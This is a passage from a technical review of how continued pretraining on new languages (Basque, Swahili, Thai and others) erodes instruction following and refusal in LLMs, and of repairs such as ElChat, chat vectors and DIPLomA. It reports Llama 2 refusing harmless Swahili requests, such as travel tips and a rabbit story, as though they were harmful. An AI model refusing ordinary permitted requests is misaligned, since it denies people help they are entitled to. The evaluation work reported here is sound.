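The result is the original matrix at $\alpha = 0$ and the adapted one at $\alpha = 1$. If the angle is small, the formula is almost an ordinary average. For an angle of 10 degrees and $\alpha = 0.5$, each matrix has a coefficient of 0.502 instead of 0.5. Unsurprisingly, then, ordinary averaging worked as well: Llama 3.1 scored 48 on IFEval with it and 47 with the spherical version.

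Only four layers differ between the two models, so merging changes only those four. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the adapted model a weight of 0.7 in the outermost layers and 0.5 in the layers just inside them. For Qwen3 they used 0.9 throughout. They did not merge the embedding matrix or the output head, because the two models have different vocabularies.

### Copying back the chat markers

The copying step restores both the input and output rows of the special tokens. The table shows the average effect of each part of the repair on Llama 3.1 across the seven languages.

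| Llama 3.1 8B with new tokens | IFEval | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 34 | 33 | 2.52 |
| Copying only | 34 | 40 | 2.53 |
| Merging only | 39 | 37 | 2.65 |
| Merging and copying | 47 | 58 | 2.92 |
| Original model | 73 | 84 | 3.93 |

Copying the original marker rows raised IFEval by 8 points after merging but did not raise it without merging. On GSM8K, copying added 7 points without merging and 21 after it. These results fit the explanation that the original rows are useful only when the layers around them are close enough to their original state. If damaged marker rows had been the main problem, restoring them should have helped in every case.

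This could happen because the end-of-turn marker's score is $h \cdot o$, where $h$ is the model's state and $o$ is the marker's output row, and training changes both, to $h'$ and $o'$. Copying back only the original row gives $h' \cdot o$, which pairs that row with a state it was never trained to match. Merging moves the state back towards $h$, so copying the row then brings the score close to its original value.

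The gain probably came more from the output rows than the input rows, because the input row of a special token hardly changes if the token never appears in the training text. Some special tokens may have appeared, though, such as the one that opens every Llama text. Copying the two sets of rows separately would show which contributed more.

Restoring the output rows should mainly help the model stop generating, which matters on IFEval because an answer that runs on can break a length limit. Repaired Qwen2.5 models stopped sooner when translating into English, after about 33 tokens on average, similar to the original model. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test restoring the rows and merging separately on Qwen2.5, so merging may have caused the earlier stopping.

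Chen and Lee address the same weakness during training, by keeping the chat markers in the training text so that the rows and layers adapt together. Nobody has compared that method with copying on the same data. Even with both of ElChat's steps, Llama remained 26 points below its original IFEval score. The merged layers still contained much of the adapted model, and the rows of ordinary English tokens kept all the changes from training. Restoring those rows too would show how much of the remaining loss came from changes to them.

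### The chat vector

A developer with access to the base model can avoid training the instruct model at all. Huang and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the instruct model's and call the difference the chat vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

They continue pretraining the base model on plain text and then add the vector:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{adapted base}} + \tau.$$

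If a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.3 in the instruct model, $\tau$ is 0.3 for that weight. If language training moves the base model's weight to 0.8, adding $\tau$ gives a final value of 1.1.

Rearranging the formula shows what the method protects:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + (\theta_{\text{adapted base}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The final model is the original instruct model plus the changes that language training made in the base model. Yong and colleagues similarly trained German adapters in BLOOM and moved them to BLOOMZ. The instruct model doesn't go through the language training itself, but the added changes can still interfere with what it learned in post-training.

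In Huang and colleagues' own tests, the interference was modest. They used the Vicuna benchmark, in which GPT-4 grades each answer to 80 varied questions on a 10-point scale. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 7.04 in English after training on Traditional Chinese and receiving the chat vector, compared with 7.91 for the original chat model. A version given Chinese fine-tuning instead of the vector scored 1.64 in English.

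The method worked much worse with the expanded vocabularies. The next table compares three ways of making an adapted assistant, with results again averaged over languages.

| Test and model | Instruct model trained directly, no repair | ElChat | Chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 54 | 39 |
| IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 47 | 38 |
| IFEval, Qwen3 14B | 55 | 60 | 30 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 70 | 50 |
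| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 58 | 33 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 14B | 68 | 81 | 45 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 16.6 | 2.1 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3 14B | 8.1 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

Adding the vector restored some instruction following. Before that, the adapted base models scored 16 (Qwen2.5), 13 (Llama) and 27 (Qwen3) on IFEval. But the finished models were no better than instruct models trained directly, except for Llama on a few tests, and the Qwen3 model was much worse.

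The vocabulary may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. The instruct model has no rows for the new tokens, so the subtraction cannot cover the full embedding and output tables. For Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral, Huang and colleagues left out the embedding matrix and output head and halved the chat vector. Breeze still scored well, with 7.77 on Vicuna. But with both tables left out, the chat markers keep the base model's rows, which have had no chat training. If Yamaguchi and colleagues handled the tables the same way, copying the instruct model's marker rows into their chat-vector models might have helped as much as it helped the merged Llama models, but they do not report testing this.

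ElChat's results are uneven. It fully restored Qwen2.5's GSM8K score and about half of its AlpacaEval score. Llama's AlpacaEval score stayed near 2 per cent, even though its IFEval score rose by 13 points. A model can apparently follow many more automatically checkable instructions without giving answers that a judge prefers. On MT-Bench, the chat vector scored slightly higher than ElChat for Llama (3.04 against 2.92).

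Merging can also undo some of the improvement in the new language. Llama's average score for translation into the seven languages was 27.5 originally, 40.6 after training with new tokens and 35.5 after ElChat. But Qwen2.5's score rose from 35.4 to 38.8 with the repair. Both repairs kept most of the speed gain from the new tokens.

The repaired models also scored higher in the target languages on MGSM, a set of manually translated arithmetic problems. Llama's Telugu score rose from 12 for the original model to 28 after training with new tokens and 41 after ElChat. Since these problems also used the chat format, restoring that format seems to have helped in languages other than English.

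### Safety scores in the target languages

Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran translated versions of TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which test the model on given options or sentences rather than on answers it writes. Most scores rose after training. The columns below are in the same order as before, and higher scores count as safer.

| Test and model | Before training | Original vocabulary | New tokens | ElChat | Chat vector |
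|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| ImplicitHate, Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| ImplicitHate, Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 36 | 53 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 46 | 22 | 37 | 25 |

Scores on the two hate-speech tests rose consistently across languages. This is evidence that the adapted models became less inclined to prefer hateful sentences in those languages, and the results don't show that training made the models less safe in this respect. But the rise probably has little to do with post-training, because merging the adapted models with the original, which had received safety training, lowered the scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the original model had the lowest scores of all, so mixing it in could be expected to lower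 them.

Better command of the language may have contributed to the rise, but it can't be the only cause. Qwen3's ToxiGen score in Bengali rose from 13 to 26 with new tokens, while its Bengali knowledge score fell from 58 to 39. Training on Bengali with the original vocabulary lowered the ToxiGen score to 10. The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends partly on how the tokenizer splits it, so changing the vocabulary could shift these scores without changing the text the model would generate for a user.

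The two hate-speech tests also give correlated scores, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated tests would be. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) computed safety scores from both datasets for 24 pretrained models and found a correlation of 0.68. That study also gave harmful sentences in ImplicitHate a toxicity value of 2.25 and benign ones a value of 1. If Yamaguchi and colleagues' implementation uses similar values, a model with no preference would not necessarily score 50, and a score of 9 or 20 is hard to interpret by itself.

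TruthfulQA is the exception to the general rise. In Llama, training with new tokens lowered the score by 14 points and the chat vector left it 11 points below the original, while ElChat kept it roughly level. Llama with its original vocabulary averaged 46, but its scores included 0 for Amharic and Tamil and 94 for Sinhala. The Sinhala model scored only 29 on four-option reading questions in Sinhala, so it is very unlikely to have recognised 94 per cent of the true statements. A fixed preference for one answer position could produce such extremes, so Llama's TruthfulQA results are weak evidence of whether training harmed truthfulness.

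None of these tests includes a harmful request, so they don't show whether any of the adapted models would still refuse one. Yamaguchi and colleagues later ran the Tülu 3 safety suite in English with OLMo 2. Running it on these models would have measured how refusal changed alongside the large fall in IFEval scores.

### Generated answers and the strength of the chat vector

Huang and colleagues' tests come closer to measuring refusal because the models had to write answers. In one test, the models continued Chinese translations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The base model trained on Chinese produced toxic outputs 8 per cent of the time, the chat model given the same training 4 per cent, and the Chinese-trained base model with the chat vector added 1 per cent. None of these models had any Chinese fine-tuning, so the gap between 4 and 1 per cent suggests that plain-text training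 weakened the chat model's tendency to avoid toxic text. But the prompts were unfinished passages, so this test did not measure refusal either.

The chat vector showed a further problem on the Chinese safety questions. Huang and colleagues added it to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another model trained on Chinese text, at full and half strength. The unsafe rates below are percentages of 200 answers per category.

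| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Answers in Chinese, % | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crimes | Vicuna score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat vector | 20.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7.07 |
| Half chat vector | 99.9 | 47.5 | 17.0 | 4.61 |
| Chinese fine-tuning, no vector | 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.58 |
| Chinese fine-tuning and half vector | 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.89 |

With the chat vector at full strength, the model gave safe answers but wrote most of them in English. At half strength, it answered in Chinese, but both its safety and its instruction following fell sharply. These declines came from weakening the chat vector, not from additional language training. Fine-tuning on Chinese prompts and answers let the model answer in Chinese without these losses, but it requires instruction data that languages such as Burmese lack.

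## Llama 3.1 adapted to Swahili, Welsh and Basque

The chat vector did little for the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with expanded vocabularies. It worked far better in *DIPLomA*, where Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 to Basque, Welsh and Swahili, keeping the model's original vocabulary and mixing English into the training text. Besides instruction following, they tested whether their models refused harmful requests in English and in each new language.

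### The DIPLomA method

DIPLomA is a version of the chat vector. Sarasua and colleagues first trained the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on plain text, using four parts target language to one part English. They then added the difference in weights between the original instruct and base models, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, which is 1 in the main results. They merged every weight, including the embedding matrix and output head, so the model also received the post-trained rows for the chat markers.

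For Basque, the researchers started from Llama-eus, an adapted base model introduced in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) and trained on 531 million words of Basque text. They trained the Welsh and Swahili models themselves, making four passes over 389 million words of Welsh web text and 490 million words of Swahili web text. The Swahili run took 556 GPU hours.

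None of the study's models is an instruct model trained directly on plain text, so the study tests a way to avoid the loss but does not measure the loss.

### Scores in the three languages

The instruction-following test has 100 varied requests, and the safety test has 100 harmful ones from the public AdvBench set. A native speaker translated the harmful requests into Basque, and Google Translate produced the Welsh and Swahili versions of both tests. GPT-4o judged the answers, and this table gives the percentage it accepted.

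| Model | Instructions, new language | Safety, new language | Instructions, English | Safety, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested in Basque | 20 | 14 | 81 | 94 |
| DIPLomA, Basque | 72 | 62 | 76 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested in Welsh | 11 | 21 | 81 | 94 |
| DIPLomA, Welsh | 73 | 86 | 81 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested in Swahili | 12 | 26 | 81 | 94 |
| DIPLomA, Swahili | 61 | 79 | 82 | 95 |

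In Swahili, instruction following rose by 49 points and safety by 53, with no measurable loss in English. A score near 80 on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the Swahili gains are far too large to be chance, while the one-point changes in English are within the margin.

Native speakers also judged the Basque answers, rating 69 per cent correct and 55 per cent safe. A professional translator found 79 per cent linguistically sound, compared with 37 per cent for the original model. The results tables include no linguistic score for Welsh or Swahili. Sarasua and colleagues had no annotators for those languages, and they did not trust GPT-4o to judge the finer points of Basque.

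GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of the human judges on 86 to 96 per cent of Basque answers. But on safety, it scored all four models in the comparison 3 to 7 points higher than the judges did. The Swahili safety score of 79 may be slightly too high for the same reason.

### What a low safety score means in a new language

The original model's low scores in the new languages may reflect incoherent answers rather than help with harmful requests. The judging instructions allowed three verdicts: safe, unsafe and, for incoherent answers, unassessable. If the reported percentage counts only safe answers, a model that understands little Swahili can score badly without giving dangerous help.

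*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in Basque without further training, and found that it gave unsafe answers to only 8 per cent of harmful requests. In the human evaluation for DIPLomA, by contrast, only 7 per cent of the same model's Basque answers counted as safe. The two studies used different prompts, but Sainz and colleagues attribute their low figure to the model's poor grasp of Basque, which led it to give inconsistent yet safe responses.

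The problem occurs in Swahili too. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a Mistral model that responded with concern to a harmful request in English. When asked in Swahili for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, it wrote confused text about Google Translate, which was neither a refusal nor useful help. DIPLomA's gain of 53 points in Swahili probably combines better refusal with better comprehension, and a count of each verdict would show how much each improvement contributed.

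### Instruction data without refusal

Sarasua and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 261,000 machine-translated Basque instructions and answers, mixed four to one with English ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's English scores fell only slightly, to 77 for instruction following and 90 for safety. Llama-eus, which had no earlier post-training, scored 63 for instruction following and 15 for safety after the same fine-tuning.

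The second model had learned to follow most English instructions but hardly ever refused, presumably because the data contained few refusals. Human judges gave it a safety score of 5 in Basque, compared with 55 for DIPLomA, which was built on the same adapted base model. Most of DIPLomA's refusal behavior must therefore have come from the weights taken from the instruct model.

Instruction following was best at $\alpha = 1.0$, but at 0.6 the model predicted held-out Basque text best and its proficiency score rose from 79 to 88. Sarasua and colleagues give no safety score at 0.6. Huang and colleagues' half-strength chat vector made Chinese-LLaMA much less safe, which is a reason to test safety before choosing 0.6.

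The Basque experiment was repeated with smaller Llama models and Gemma 2 2B. Across the four Basque models, English instruction-following scores fell by 4 to 9 points, while English safety scores rose or fell by at most 5. Gemma's safety score in Basque rose from 20 to 85, but the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, reached only 21.

### Removing the English text

Sarasua and colleagues made a second Basque version by training the base model on Basque alone, then adding the same difference in weights. This version provides the most informative comparison for forgetting.

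| Text used for language training | Instructions, Basque | Instructions, English | Safety, Basque | Safety, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 20 | 81 | 14 | 94 |
| Basque and English, 80:20 | 72 | 76 | 62 | 94 |
| Basque only | 70 | 10 | 72 | 72 |

When the training text included no English, the finished model lost 71 points on English instruction following and 22 on English safety. With one-fifth of the text in English, it lost 5 points on instruction following and none on safety. The English text protected both abilities even though it was ordinary web text with no conversations or refusals.

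In the Basque-only version, the changes from language training evidently interfered with the post-training Sarasua and colleagues added afterwards. Training the instruct model directly would produce different gradients, so it might do more or less damage.

The fall to 10 may also exaggerate the loss of instruction following. GPT-4o had to judge each answer's quality in the expected language, and a model trained only on Basque might answer English requests in Basque. GPT-4o would probably mark such an answer wrong, but it could still count a refusal in Basque as safe. Identifying the language of each answer, as Li and Lee did for Llama 2, would show how much of the gap between 71 and 22 points comes from answers in the wrong language.

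### An instruct model trained on plain Basque text

Sainz and colleagues compared 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some started directly from the instruct model, and others started from the base model or a Basque-adapted base model. They trained these versions on different combinations of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. The Basque corpus contained about 1.2 billion words, or 3.5 billion tokens, and training passed over it four times.

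They ranked the models in an arena, where Basque speakers typed requests and chose between the answers of two unnamed models. About 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. The ranking gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \text{score}_i = 1000 + 400\,\theta_i.$$

By this formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 56 per cent of comparisons, and one with a 220-point lead wins about 63 per cent.

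The table shows the versions that started from the instruct model. The model writes out its working for the arithmetic problems, which come from MGSM, while the reading test is multiple choice.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena score in Basque | Basque tests, average | English reading | English arithmetic | Spanish arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 722 | 51.8 | 92.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
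| Basque text only | 942 | 62.7 | 90.2 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 1038 | 64.2 | 91.0 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Basque text, Basque instructions | 1050 | 63.7 | 90.7 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Basque text, both kinds | 1050 | 64.2 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 72.8 |

Training on plain Basque text made Llama 3.1 much more useful to Basque speakers but lowered its English arithmetic score by 18.8 points. Its English reading score fell by only 2.5 points. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern after training on Chinese, when its written answers got worse but its multiple-choice scores did not drop much.

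The arena score combines a gain in Basque with any loss of assistant behaviour, so it can't show the loss alone, but the effect of adding instructions gives some indication of its size. English instructions, which taught no Basque, raised the score by 96 points, and Basque instructions raised it by 108, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from restoring general assistant behaviour that training on plain text had weakened, and relatively little from practice at answering in Basque.

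The study includes no instruction-following test such as IFEval, so it does not show how many English instructions the model trained on plain text still follows.

### Replay with the model's own instructions

Meta has not released the post-training data of Llama 3.1 Instruct, so Sainz and colleagues used the model to generate similar data for replay. They gave it the chat template up to the start of the user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible user request and then answered it. They removed duplicates, repetitive text and pairs that the model rated as poor, then translated the rest with the Basque-adapted base model.

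One million English instructions contained 350 million tokens, about a tenth as many as the Basque corpus. Adding them recovered 68 per cent of the loss on English arithmetic, compared with 19 per cent for Basque instructions alone and 87 per cent for instructions in both languages. Using four million English instructions instead of one million barely changed the test scores, and the answers tended to be worse in a small internal comparison.

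Arithmetic scores in Spanish also recovered 9 to 12 of the 17.6 points lost, although neither the corpus nor the instructions were designed to include Spanish. Replay seems to have restored some of the model's general ability to write out a solution, which isn't specific to the language of the instructions.

Adding instructions lowered scores on other tests. On English story completion, where the model chooses between given endings, the score was 83.3 after training on plain Basque text, close to the original model's 83.5. It fell to 76.3 when English instructions were added, and to 74.1 with both kinds of instructions. A developer who looked only at the average of the nine English tests would miss this drop, because the average was similar with and without instructions.

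### Safety after replay

Sainz and colleagues ran their safety test on the version trained with English instructions, a base model trained on the same data, and the original instruct models. They did not test the model trained on plain text alone, whose result would matter most here. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by three people.

| Model | Unsafe, Basque | Unsafe, English |
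|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct, untouched | 8 | 4 |
| 8B Instruct, Basque text and English instructions | 24 | 16 |
| 8B base, Basque text and English instructions | 44 | 20 |
| 70B Instruct, untouched | 20 | 8 |
| 70B Instruct, Basque text and English instructions | 4 | 4 |

They conclude that much of the original safety training carried over, but the test was too small to establish this. It had 50 prompts, some of them harmless, and every percentage is a multiple of 4, which suggests that 25 were harmful. The rise in English from 4 to 16 per cent would then be a change from one unsafe answer to four, and the rate for the 70B model fell.

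The 8B result is still a reason for caution. The generated instructions covered general requests, code, mathematics, arithmetic and translation, but no category targeted harmful requests. Replay of this kind may therefore preserve instruction following better than it preserves refusal. Sainz and colleagues did not try giving the original model harmful requests and adding its refusals to the generated data, which would take little extra work.

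The 70B model's English arithmetic score also stayed at 94.8. Larger models may be more resistant to such losses, but there was no 70B run on plain text alone for comparison.

### An early collapse in base models

Both Basque studies tested the models only after training. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, followed a model during training and found serious damage within the first few steps. They worked only with base models and did not test refusal, so their results are relevant to how forgetting happens but don't show whether an assistant becomes less safe.

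The researchers measured in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Their test, Copain, uses only numbers and letters, so a model doesn't need to know any particular language to do it. A prompt might contain "12, 40, 7: 40" and "31, 5, 18: 31", followed by "6, 22, 15:". The model has to infer that the answer is the largest number and write 22.

Llama 2 7B's Copain score dropped almost to zero in the first few steps of training on Basque alone, then partly recovered. When one-fifth of the training text was English, the score fell only slightly. The next table gives results at the end of training. The Basque score is an average over exam, trivia and reading questions.

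| Training of Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity | Basque questions, % | Copain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Basque only, a tenth of the learning rate | 8.29 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Basque with English throughout | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Basque with English in the first tenth of steps | 3.08 | 35.1 | 42.9 |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
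| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0 | 39.6 |

The first and third training runs reached similar perplexities, 3.58 and 3.35, although one model had lost more than half of its in-context learning. The validation text came from the same corpus as the training text, and ordinary Basque articles contain no lists of worked examples. A model can therefore predict these articles well even after losing the ability to use such examples. When Elhady and colleagues measured the perplexity of answers to few-shot questions, it rose sharply just as the Copain score fell. The two runs' accuracy on the Basque questions diverged only thousands of steps later.

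They connect the collapse with how far the weights moved. After 100 steps, the Basque-only model's weights had moved seven times as far from their original values as those of the model also trained on English, and after 1,000 steps they had moved 15 times as far. They also report that the Basque-only model moved further in its first ten steps than the model with English did in the whole run. This is surprising, because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps and should have been about 1 per cent of its peak at step ten.

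Including English text in the first tenth of training was enough to prevent lasting damage to Llama 2 when it was trained on Basque, which supports the idea of a critical early period. LoRA preserved most of the model's in-context learning but barely improved its answers to Basque questions, similar to AdaLoRA's effect on OLMo 2.

The third alternative, weight averaging, uses no English at all. After each step in the Basque runs, it replaces the new weights $\theta'_t$ with

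$$\theta_t = 0.92\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,\theta'_t.$$

If the ordinary training step adds $u_t$, so that $\theta'_t = \theta_{t-1} + u_t$, this simplifies to

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,u_t.$$

As written, then, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 0.08. But when Elhady and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the model learned Basque poorly and its Copain score was only 29.4. The two results conflict unless the code differs from the formula or the preliminary low-rate runs differed in some other way, such as length. The experiment needs to be repeated before developers can rely on weight averaging.

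The collapse also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.3 on Copain before training and 41.2 after training on Basque alone, so any early damage had disappeared by the end. The model already predicted Basque well before training (perplexity 2.18), which made the change of language less abrupt.

A general loss of in-context learning is unlikely to explain why the Basque-only version of DIPLomA, which used the same base model, scored 10 on English instructions. The loss may instead be specific to English. Copain uses numbers and letters, so it would not detect a tendency to answer English requests in Basque.

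### Swahili models released to the public

English text can also help for a reason unrelated to forgetting. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens, mostly in African languages. Replacing 40 per cent of the mixture with educational English pages raised the average score on exam questions in African languages from 33.2 to 34.3.

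To find out whether the language or the content of the educational English pages mattered, the researchers translated some of them into Swahili with GPT-4o and ran shorter training runs. On Swahili exam questions, the model scored 41.0 after training on ordinary Swahili text, 42.6 when 40 per cent of the text was educational English, and 46.0 when that 40 per cent was educational Swahili instead. For knowledge, the quality of the content mattered more than whether it was in English. The experiment does not show that translated pages would protect an instruct model's English behaviour as well as English pages do.

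Lugha-Llama started from a base model, so it had no trained refusal to lose, and its tests covered knowledge, arithmetic, inference and question answering. Jacaranda Health also started from a base model, but added post-training. Its *Model Card for UlizaLlama3* describes training the base version of Llama 3 8B on 11.3 gigabytes of Swahili text with LoRA, then on 66,280 instructions and answers that included safety examples. Its *Model Card for AfroLlama3* describes a larger set of 331,400 pairs, also including safety data, in Swahili, four other African languages and English.

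The model card for UlizaLlama3 gives no refusal scores from before or after training and tells users to run their own safety tests. The model must have learned any refusals mainly from the new safety examples, because its training started from a checkpoint with no post-training.

It is less clear which version of Llama 2 the first UlizaLlama started from, because Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama* doesn't specify base or chat. The developers added a Swahili vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, trained on 321.5 million Swahili tokens and then fine-tuned on instructions. They don't report a refusal test, but three sample answers show why such a test would also need to include harmless requests.

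Llama 2 refused three harmless requests in Swahili because it misunderstood them. It took a request for the ten best places to visit in Kenya as a request for help with drug trafficking, a request for a story about a rabbit as an ethnic insult, and a question about headaches as a demand for slurs. UlizaLlama answered all three. If Llama 2 misread the harmful requests in a test in the same way, it would score well on refusal, and a model that had learned Swahili would appear to have become less safe.

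Some developers start from an instruct model. Alfaxad Eyembe fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B IT, Google's instruct version, to make *Alfaxad/gemma2-9b-swahili-it* (2025), which is advertised for its results on Swahili knowledge and sentiment tests. Comparing a model like this with its starting checkpoint would directly measure how the adaptation changed refusal.

Tools for testing refusal in African languages are beginning to appear. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides safety data in ten of these languages, with English translations, and a classifier that separates refusals from other responses. Running the same prompts in English and an African language through a model before and after adaptation would show whether it still refuses in both.

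## Thai and Hindi models released to the public

Reports on several Thai models give more detail about training than Jacaranda Health published for Swahili. One documents an instruct model that lost nearly all its instruction following during continued pretraining. But nobody appears to have published refusal measurements for an instruct model immediately before and after plain-text training on Thai or Hindi.

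Continued pretraining can erase instruction following and refusal only in a model that starts from an instruct checkpoint, and public descriptions often leave the starting checkpoint unclear. For example, Stanford CRFM's *ThaiExam Leaderboard in HELM* (2024) traces OpenThaiGPT and SambaLingo-Thai-Chat to Llama 2, and Sailor to Qwen1.5, but does not specify whether the developers began with the base or chat versions.

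Four technical reports give more detail about Thai. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3 of a model family for Southeast Asian languages, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026) describes a recent successor. *Typhoon 2* (Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) covers a family of Thai models from the company SCB 10X. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (Lertpiya, Khamnuansin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3 adapted for a Thai bank.

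| Model | Starting checkpoint | New training text | Vocabulary | Later training | Instruction following | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 200 billion tokens, 25% English | No change described | Instructions, preferences, merging | English IFEval: 77.0 at the start, 16.6 after the text, 80.4 at the end | Not tested |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | Gemma 2 9B, apparently base | 200 billion tokens, 25% English | No change described | Instructions, preferences, merging | English IFEval: 20.4, 30.1, 81.9 | Not tested |
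| Typhoon 2 8B | Llama 3.1 8B base | Sample from a collection with about 17 billion Thai tokens, mixed with 50% English | Kept | Instructions | English IFEval: 76.4 at the end (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: 77.6) | No score in the main results |
| ThaiLLM-8B-Instruct | Qwen3 8B base | 63 billion Thai tokens | Kept | Merging with Qwen3 8B | Tested only for answering in Thai | 26.8% of harmful Thai requests (Qwen3 8B: 34.6%) |
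| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano base | 150 billion tokens, mostly instructions, reasoning, code and translations | Kept | Instructions, distillation | Part of an overall score of 51.6 (Nemotron: 46.1) | No headline figure |

Only the first row shows a known instruct model before and after continued pretraining. In the third and fourth rows, the models in brackets are separate models that Meta and Alibaba post-trained from the same base, so those comparisons do not measure forgetting.

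### How SEA-LION v3 lost its instruction following

Ng and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a mixture of 55 per cent Southeast Asian languages, 25 per cent English and 20 per cent code. They chose these proportions after trial runs on 10 billion tokens each. The learning rate peaked at 1e-5, a third of the rate Li and Lee used for Llama 2.

The English IFEval score fell by 60.5 points, to 16.6. Meta's base version of the same model scores 12.7, so the training erased about 94 per cent of the instruct model's lead over the base model. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, the Thai instruction-following score fell from 63 to 23. The base model scores 9, so the training erased about three-quarters of the lead in Thai, a smaller share than in English.

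Yamaguchi and colleagues had trained the same instruct model on only 500 million tokens and changed about a quarter of its weights, yet its IFEval score fell from 73 to 30. SEA-LION used 400 times as much text and lost about 1.4 times as many points. Much of the damage can evidently occur early in training, and a score that has almost reached the base model's has little room to fall further.

Using English text for a quarter of the mixture did not prevent this. A fifth was enough in DIPLomA, but there Sarasua and colleagues added the post-training after the language training, so the English text did not have to preserve it directly.

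Ng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the English text helped to limit catastrophic forgetting, because the further-trained model matched or beat Meta's base model on most English tests. But they started from the instruct model, which averaged 27.9 over six English tests, and the further-trained model averaged 16.6. IFEval accounts for about nine-tenths of that fall. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell by less than 2 points, although the score on difficult mathematics problems fell from 17.5 to 9.9.

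The remaining 3.9-point lead over the base model on IFEval is weak evidence that any post-training survived. The Gemma version gained 9.7 points over its own base model during the same training. If it started from that base model, as it did according to the method section, the new text alone can raise the score by that much. But according to the discussion of results, both versions were trained from instruct models.

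These two differences also explain a pair of odd figures in the paper. Ng and colleagues credit the first stage of instruction tuning with IFEval gains of 3.86 points for Llama and 9.72 for Gemma. Those numbers are exactly the gaps between the further-trained models' scores and those of Meta's and Google's base models. Instruction tuning actually raised the scores by 46.3 and 26.8 points.

The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper tabulates base and further-trained models separately from instruct models, and the two groups may have received different prompts. In Tamil, the base version of Llama 3.1 scores 38.9 on language tasks and the instruct version only 15.4, and Qwen2.5 and Sailor 2 show similar gaps. Post-training is unlikely to have removed so much Tamil from three different models. If Ng and colleagues tested the further-trained model without a chat template, some of the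 fall on IFEval reflects the change of format. Running all the checkpoints with and without the template would show how much.

### What later training and merging restored

After the plain-text training, Ng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 9.5 million instruction pairs, mainly in English and about reasoning, mathematics and code, and then on 7.3 million more, 5 million of them in Southeast Asian languages. They then alternated between merging and preference tuning. The next table shows the Llama version's results after each step. The last column is the average score on tests of Thai understanding, generation and reasoning.

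| Checkpoint | English IFEval | Thai instructions | Thai MT-Bench | Thai language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.0 | 63 | 54.3 | 45.3 |
| After continued pretraining | 16.6 | 23 | No score | 42.8 |
| After mainly English instructions | 62.9 | 59 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| After multilingual instructions | 78.8 | 67 | 47.0 | 50.9 |
| After merging the first three trained checkpoints | 76.2 | 67 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
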